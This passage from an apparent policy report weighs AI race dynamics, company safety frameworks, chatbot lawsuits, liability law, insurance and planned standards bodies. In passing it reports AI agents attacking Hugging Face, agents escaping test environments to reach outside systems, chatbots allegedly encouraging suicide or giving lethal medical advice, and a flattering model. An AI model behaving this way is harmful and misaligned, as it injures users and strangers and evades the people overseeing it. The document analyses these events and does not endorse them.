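With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so the risk it takes seldom takes effect, but each cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. If enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5, both teams in a two-team race take full precautions, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls from 80% to 60%.

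Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with *e* at 1:

| Teams | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

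A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster.

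Adding teams can reduce the danger. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, for instance, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Nobody knows the real value of *µ* or *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It leaves out customers, courts, regulators and near misses from which the teams could learn. Tsoy's model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that precautions help a company win customers, and in it competition between deployers often raised safety. Tsoy's model seems closer to the case of a pharmacy assistant that gives bad advice, and the race model closer to that of a developer deciding how long to test a model that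 could attack strangers' computers.

Much depends on *e*. A team that feared a disaster ten times as much as losing would have an *e* of 0.1, and with *µ* at 1, even ten such teams would take full precautions when nobody knows anyone's capability. That is encouraging, since most people would much rather see a competitor succeed than cause a catastrophe. But a purely profit-seeking firm that would go bankrupt either way has no reason to prefer losing to causing a disaster, so its *e* is 1. Developers may also believe that a win by the wrong competitor would itself be a catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

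The danger comes from teams knowing about their rivals' capabilities, not their precautions. If teams could check how careful the others were being, they might be able to agree to stay careful and keep to that agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the race but don't include them in their formulas.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its original 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company caught in such a race would find that promise hard to keep. Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026.

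The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide measures because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

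In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
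- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead, governments moved slowly and put more weight on competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND says that the highest level of security against the theft of a model is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

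Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive's explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

What remains is a set of promises about the most capable future models that depend on what rivals do. These are the terms of the February version, which Anthropic has updated three times since:

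| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
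| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The top row is much like the race model, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The second row offers a way out of the race, because a company that promises to match careful rivals gives them less reason to fear losing their position by being careful. But this requires strong evidence about all of those rivals. The bottom row matters most for the claim that markets make AI safe without regulation, because a competitive market may well produce a careless rival. Anthropic writes that the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide whether each leading developer's safety case is good enough.

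Anthropic kept some promises that apply whatever its rivals do, including one to maintain or improve its filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says that the old policy pushed it to develop those filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy therefore seems to have led companies to compete on safety while they could easily afford the safeguards, but Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause before keeping it became expensive.

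In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on those of its rivals. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, limiting what its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

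The reasoning is sound when a single case is considered alone. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents fewer attacks. But the provision lets developers lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. If several companies followed the same rule, each could truthfully say that its own change had made little difference. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that small increases in risk from models anyone can download can add up to a large one.

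### Slowing down

Safeguards have not always weakened when developers weakened their promises. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run of that training on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In a pure race, no company would do this voluntarily, but OpenAI was responding to its own failure and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be extremely capable at cyberattacks.

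In his September essay, Amodei argued that the industry should slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. Over the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

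He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Companies can't take the second step by themselves, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Relying on competition to make products safer can therefore be an obstacle when safety requires competitors to slow down together.

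Amodei also said that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. His statement is good evidence because he is an insider arguing against his industry's short-term interests, but he is not disinterested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the incentives and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown could help it keep its lead. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, responded favorably to the proposal. That fits the race model, in which every team would be better off if all of them slowed down.

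In his November essay, Amodei defended what he calls a "Race to the Top", which works partly through the job market. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This pressure doesn't depend on customers, so it could protect strangers whom buyers ignore. It is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about AI's dangers, but the evidence for its strength is mainly Amodei's own account. It should work best for practices that cost a company less than losing the researchers would.

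Amodei grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that Anthropic raises other companies' standards more when it leads, but also speeds up the whole field. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. It would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to think otherwise.

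On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its safety image to court investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened" its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signers include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed.

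Anthropic announced the February change publicly and explained it at length, so it is unfair to say the company made it quietly. The charge that Anthropic is racing toward something it considers dangerous is harder to dismiss. Its leaders acknowledge the tension and argue that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. Outsiders can't settle the matter by looking at the company's motives, because in the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, both teams cut precautions even though both would prefer everyone to take them in full.

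### Self-driving cars

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that competition in AI generally leads to disaster. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that races to the bottom happen only in some sectors, and that others reward caution. Their example is self-driving cars, where safer companies have outlasted careless ones.

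The history largely supports them. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber suspended its testing, and two years later it sold its self-driving unit. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, outlasted both. Neither victim was a passenger, so this is good evidence that companies don't always ignore harm to strangers.

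Investors and regulators both contributed to Uber's and GM's decisions to leave the business. No authority ordered them to leave. The work was expensive and success was far off, and damaged reputations made both problems worse. But Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's permission to test, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of its accident. California's motor vehicle department also accused Cruise of withholding video of what its car had done. Customers could hardly have punished the company for something they hadn't seen. GM gave up more than a year after California suspended the permits, and the suspension probably influenced its decision.

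Tesla, however, kept selling driver-assistance software through years of fatal crashes and federal investigations. Its system required a human driver, who often took the blame, and Tesla did not need the kind of permit that Cruise lost.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety considerations limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. They don't credit markets alone for such limits, which they say are "often enforced through regulation" in high-stakes uses of AI, as in the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. Where new high-stakes uses appear, they say, society "can and must regulate them", as it did by introducing new curbs on automated trading after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.

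A car crash is also much easier to trace than most harm from a language model. It happens in one place, the police come, and the company's name is usually on the car. A person who loses her savings to a scam message has no comparable evidence to show a court or a newspaper. Companies may well be rewarded for caution in sectors where outsiders can see the harm and identify the company responsible, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but outsiders can usually do neither in cases of fraud and cyberattacks.

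They also expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use in products rather than from its development. If that were right, the regulators of cars, medicines and banks could deal with most of the danger, each in its own sector. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's research systems, outside all of those sectors, and OpenAI had not needed a permit to start them.

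## Courts and insurers as the outside check

People who aren't an AI company's customers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue it if its product harms them. If they win, the company pays for the harm, as premise 3 of the market argument requires, even if no buyer noticed it. An insurer that expects to pay such claims also has a reason to demand a safer product, as fire insurers did when they backed Underwriters Laboratories.

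### How liability changes what a firm spends

Suppose a provider sells a medical assistant that might give many patients the same wrong dose, which would do $20 million of harm. The provider can test for this error not at all, quickly or thoroughly. These yearly figures are invented:

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
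| None | $0 | 10% | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Basic | $0.5 million | 4% | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Thorough | $1.0 million | 2% | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |

Basic testing is best for society because it has the lowest total cost, counting both testing and harm. But if nobody can sue and buyers don't notice the harm, the provider pays only for the testing, so it does none.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains how two legal rules correct this. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes. The provider therefore bears the cost of both testing and accidents, and chooses basic testing. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires basic testing, a provider that does it spends $0.5 million and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. That is cheaper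 than either alternative, so the provider again chooses basic testing.

The negligence rule requires the court to decide how much care was due and how much the firm took. That is difficult when even specialists have no settled way to judge whether a developer has tested its model enough. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause.

A careful firm can also ignore the remaining harm under the negligence rule. Suppose the assistant earns the provider $1 million a year before safety costs and benefits nobody else. Even with basic testing, its total cost to society is $1.3 million, so it shouldn't be on the market. Strict liability would make the provider withdraw it, but under negligence the provider would keep selling it and make $0.5 million.

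Neither rule works well if victims seldom sue. If a provider expects to pay for only one accident in ten, its expected bill for skipping the tests is $200,000, which is less than the tests cost. Courts could in principle correct this by multiplying the damages by ten in the cases that succeed, but the award here would then be $200 million, which the provider may be unable to pay.

### Shavell's four tests

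Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, compares them on these points:

- **Knowledge.** If the firm understands the risk better than a regulator does, liability lets it choose its own precautions. A regulator might require the wrong ones.
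- **Ability to pay.** A firm that can't pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it. A safety rule applies however poor the firm is.
- **Chance of a suit.** Liability has little effect on a firm that expects to escape it, for instance because victims can't identify who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts do their work only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise firms that may never hurt anyone.

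The tests give different answers for a chatbot that harms its user and a model that a criminal uses in a large cyberattack.

| Test | Chatbot harms its user | Model used in a large cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The provider knows more, since it has the model and the chats | Providers know their models; governments may know more about attackers |
| Ability to pay | A large provider can pay for individual deaths; a startup may not be able to | Few or no providers could pay for the worst attacks |
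| Chance of a suit | Good if the family finds the chats, poor if the harm looks like ordinary illness | Poor, because victims rarely know which model the attacker used |
| Administrative cost | Lower for liability while suits are few | Probably lower for regulation, with few developers to supervise and many victims |

For the chatbot, the tests mostly favor liability, at least when the provider is rich and the harm leaves a clear record. For the cyberattack, every test except knowledge favors regulation, and on knowledge neither side has a clear advantage.

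A provider can also argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that defense, even victims who can identify the model will often receive no compensation.

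Governments can combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that the regulator doesn't know enough about each firm's risk, and that some firms expect to escape suits or be unable to pay. Under those conditions, either method can be better than the other, but using both is generally best. Regulation sets a minimum for firms that don't fear a lawsuit, and liability gives the others a reason to exceed it. For a cyberattack, though, liability would add little unless victims could identify the model used.

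### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In the article that supplied the examples of Tylenol and Audi, Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability may do more harm than good for many widely sold products. They argue that a firm already has reasons to be careful, because it could lose sales and has to obey safety regulations, so liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond that. Polinsky and Shavell found no measurable addition for any of the widely sold products that researchers had studied. Their argument doesn't assume that juries are biased or that awards are too high.

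They apply the same reasoning to compensation, since many victims would get some money from their own insurance anyway. Awards for pain and suffering raise prices, so buyers in effect pay for insurance against pain and suffering, which they ordinarily don't want. Higher prices can also warn buyers that a product is dangerous, but legal costs can push prices too high and put people off products that are worth buying.

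The main drawback of lawsuits is their legal costs. Victims and firms together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, if users of a faulty chatbot won $100 million, the two sides would spend more than $100 million on legal expenses. The compensation only moves money from the firm to the users, so the suits would have to prevent a lot of future harm to be worth that cost.

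Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a whole body of law. It consists largely of anecdotes about falling sales and inconclusive studies of whether strict liability deters better than negligence. Such studies can't show what firms would do if injured customers had no claim. Goldberg and Zipursky also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much and leave out the principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

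Goldberg and Zipursky point out that the argument, if accepted, would remove even ordinary negligence claims over widely sold products, leaving customers with fewer rights than under an English ruling of 1842. That ruling let only direct buyers sue a careless seller, so it would have barred the pharmacy's customer from suing the provider. Goldberg and Zipursky admit that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but they see this as a reason to repair it.

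Polinsky and Shavell are right to count only the safety that liability adds, but how much it adds depends on what else protects the customer. They consider their case against product liability strongest for products such as drugs and cars, where buyers and regulators both watch for danger. No federal agency approves general-purpose chatbots as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and buyers often can't see the harm. Liability can therefore add more safety for chatbots than for cars.

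Anyone who opposes both regulation and liability can't rely on Polinsky and Shavell's argument, since it depends partly on regulation to keep products safe. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, because the firm loses no sales when it hurts them.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

The best-known American case concerns Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Garcia blamed his death on his extensive and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, and that her suit led to a wave of others.

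In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement makes the companies pay, but other developers don't learn from it how much care a court would have required.

OpenAI and Google now face similar suits:

- The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.
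- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, according to Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*.
- Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- A North Carolina couple say that Google's Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes it as a product liability case, which moved to a federal court in California in November 2026.

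Another suit resembles the pharmacy example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They accuse OpenAI of in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The plaintiffs in all these cases still have to prove what the chatbot did and that it caused the harm, which can be hard when the user was already ill. None of the suits filed this autumn has reached trial.

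Companies changed their products after the early lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. But the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and California had passed a law on them in October. The lawsuits probably helped, but the timing doesn't show how much they mattered compared with regulators, lawmakers and bad publicity.

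Character.AI's change also came more than a year and a half after Setzer's death. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, because many users complained. Lawsuits are much slower, but they can address harms that most customers never notice or don't mind.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in March 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also cites "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement."

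An auction in December produced two winning bids. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid for the app, brand and AI models at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. The other bid, $20 million from Disney, is mainly for a license to the company's technology and other intellectual property. A court still has to consider the sale.

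The bids total a little over $52 million, about the minimum the company owes. In an American bankruptcy, people with unsettled injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the case, and share what remains with other creditors. The buyer usually takes the business free of old claims, so the app could keep operating while some of the people it injured receive only part of what a court would have awarded.

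Garcia also sued Google, which could certainly pay. Google had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal. One remedy Shavell lists for firms that can't pay is to hold liable a richer company that partly controls them, but many startups have no such partner.

The sale also created a new risk for the company's young users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block it because it included private chats. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Only the attorneys general and the bankruptcy court could still stop the sale. A company that is closing down has little future business to protect, so its reputation and the threat of damages give it little reason to guard those chats.

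### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so courts will still have to decide how safe a chatbot should be.

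The directive makes lawsuits over software easier to win. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. Victims can claim for physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of personal data files. A maker also remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates.

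This largely meets Shavell's test of whether the firm would be sued when a chatbot harms its user. It does much less to meet that test for cyberattacks, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for business. A hospital that had to close for a week after an attack would need another legal basis for its claim. The directive also doesn't ensure that a bankrupt developer can pay damages.

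### How an insurer can require safety

An insurer can make a client safer by basing the premium on risk. If the provider in the example buys full insurance and the insurer can see how much testing the provider does, a fair premium equals the expected harm: $2 million with no testing, $0.8 million with basic testing and $0.4 million with thorough testing. The provider pays both the premium and the testing costs, so it chooses basic testing, where the total is lowest, as it would under strict liability.

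If the insurer can't see the tests, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the provider runs them. The provider can then save $0.5 million by skipping them, and the insurer pays for the extra accidents. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard". One remedy is to make the provider bear part of the loss. If it bears half of any harm, skipping the tests costs it an expected $1 million, while basic testing costs it $0.9 million, including its share of the remaining harm, so it tests. If it bears only a quarter, skipping the tests is cheaper.

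Insurers can also inspect a client, require it to follow a safety code, or refuse to pay when it breaks the terms. A pharmacy's insurer might require a pharmacist to review a sample of the AI assistant's answers every week, and send someone to check that the reviews are done.

Compulsory insurance can also help when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the provider has only $5 million. That is the most it can lose in a $20 million accident, so skipping the tests has an expected cost of $0.5 million. Full insurance and basic testing would cost $1.3 million, so the provider won't buy insurance voluntarily. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can see the tests, basic testing becomes the cheapest choice again. Shavell (2005) analyzes this remedy along with minimum asset requirements and notes that governments have used such requirements in driving, hazardous waste, construction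 and banking.

### Insurance for the most capable models

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although it didn't fund the research. Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. Some have enforced safety codes, audited clients and paid for safety research. Others have set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

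In Trout's framework, insurance improves safety only if firms are taking too little care for reasons an insurer could correct, and the insurer is able and willing to correct them. Insurers have less room to improve safety with small risks and with accidents that hurt customers, because market pressure already adds to the pressure from liability. They have the most room with catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

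In Trout's view, the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, meet the first condition. They spend too little on safety research because the costs come early and rivals share the benefits. They are also racing for market share. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but each company would bear only part of the harm. Young firms backed by venture capital are also prone to overconfidence.

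Trout doesn't expect the second condition to be met without government action, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He therefore considers a law that would make a few major developers insure against catastrophes. He prefers a single specialized insurer, because rival insurers might cut their premiums and safety demands to attract clients. Ideally the developers would own the insurer as a mutual. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to want them to be careful.

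The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses only to insure itself, because they bring in no outsider with money at stake. Trout thinks a broad, shallow mandate would be worse because it would spread insurers' attention over many companies and routine harms, where they can add less.

A specialized insurer could have more power over a developer than today's outside evaluators do. OpenAI decides how much access its evaluators get, but an insurer could make access a condition of coverage that the developer legally needs. The insurer would also lose money if it underestimated the risk.

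An insurer would still have to estimate the risk of catastrophe. METR's reviewers saw confidential material and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in that risk. An insurer would face the same uncertainty, with no record of past AI catastrophes to guide its premiums. Trout answers this objection partly by studying how insurers price cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. These precedents are useful, but AI systems can gain new abilities every few months, unlike nuclear reactors.

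An insurer's money is limited too, so it would have little reason to care how far the losses from a disaster exceeded its cover. Trout's proposal is also still external regulation, because it gives private insurers much of the work of supervision but depends on a government to make developers accept it.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk, and some are withdrawing coverage for it. In late 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Because the exclusions are optional, whether a pharmacy is covered for a chatbot's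 mistakes may depend on its policy.

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to offer a specialized policy, developed by the startup Armilla, for companies whose AI tools make costly errors. It pays if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it, so someone has to measure the tool's performance before the policy starts. This kind of inspection can improve safety, but here it addresses ordinary business errors rather than catastrophes.

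An insurance exclusion can make a pharmacy more careful, because the pharmacy would have to pay for the assistant's mistakes itself. But a small pharmacy may be unable to pay for a serious injury, and the injured customer could go uncompensated.

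## Industry standards bodies and the dispute over mandatory rules

An insurer that wants to cover only well-tested AI products needs someone to test them. Fire insurers solved a similar problem in 1894 by backing a private laboratory, and many opponents of AI regulation hope for a modern equivalent. One of that laboratory's successors now certifies AI products, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The effectiveness of such schemes depends largely on who pays the tester, who can refuse testing and what happens when a product fails.

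### UL's certificate for AI products

UL Solutions, the listed company that now runs UL's testing business, published UL 3115 on October 31, 2025, and announced a certification service three days later. UL Solutions (2025) calls the document an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria the company writes itself for technologies without an established UL standard. A product that meets the criteria may carry the UL mark.

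Assessors consider whether the product is robust, reliable, secure and free from bias, and whether its maker handles data properly, keeps records, provides for human oversight and controls changes over the product's life. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains that assessors judge a product against its intended use and risk profile, and can apply UL 3115 alongside older safety standards. For a robot vacuum cleaner, an older standard might cover the battery and motor, while UL 3115 covers the software that steers it. Two well-known alternatives, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, concern how an organization manages AI, so a company could follow either and still sell a bad product.

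This kind of assessment would work fairly well for the pharmacy's assistant, because it has one purpose, but badly for the provider's underlying model, which people use for thousands. The model was not intended for some of the worst uses, such as writing scam messages.

A kettle sold in a shop is the same as the one tested in the laboratory, but a provider can replace the model behind a pharmacy's AI assistant overnight. UL Solutions recognizes that AI products increasingly learn and receive wireless updates, and its assessors can check that a maker has a procedure for managing them. A good procedure makes a bad update less likely, but assessors can't tell from it how the next version will answer a question about pills. OpenAI had a release procedure when it released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. If the pharmacy earned a certificate in January and its provider replaced the model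 every two months, customers would have used five uncertified models by the end of the year, unless UL tested each one.

UL Solutions names no certified product in its launch announcement or on its service page. Some makers may have earned the mark without publicity, but neither document indicates that a leading provider has submitted a language model.

The maker pays for the assessment, as makers have paid UL since 1916. UL Solutions also sells advice to AI companies, which gives it another reason to please them. It does not offer consulting to its certification customers in European medical devices, to avoid a conflict of interest. Still, UL was strict about electric irons while their makers were paying its fees, so the bigger weakness is probably that makers can decline the assessment, or fail it and still sell the product without the mark. A hospital chain could require the mark from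 its suppliers, an insurer could require it from its clients, and a law could require it from everyone, as New York's did for e-bike batteries.

### The standards body that three AI companies are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a private body to test the most capable models. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the scheme would work like this:

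1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
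4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the standards body's money, because good researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

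The proposal quickly attracted support, including from the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

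By then the plan no longer included federal oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds, in the Chinese-language account *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

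According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the original report on the revised plan, the companies hope to launch the group without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

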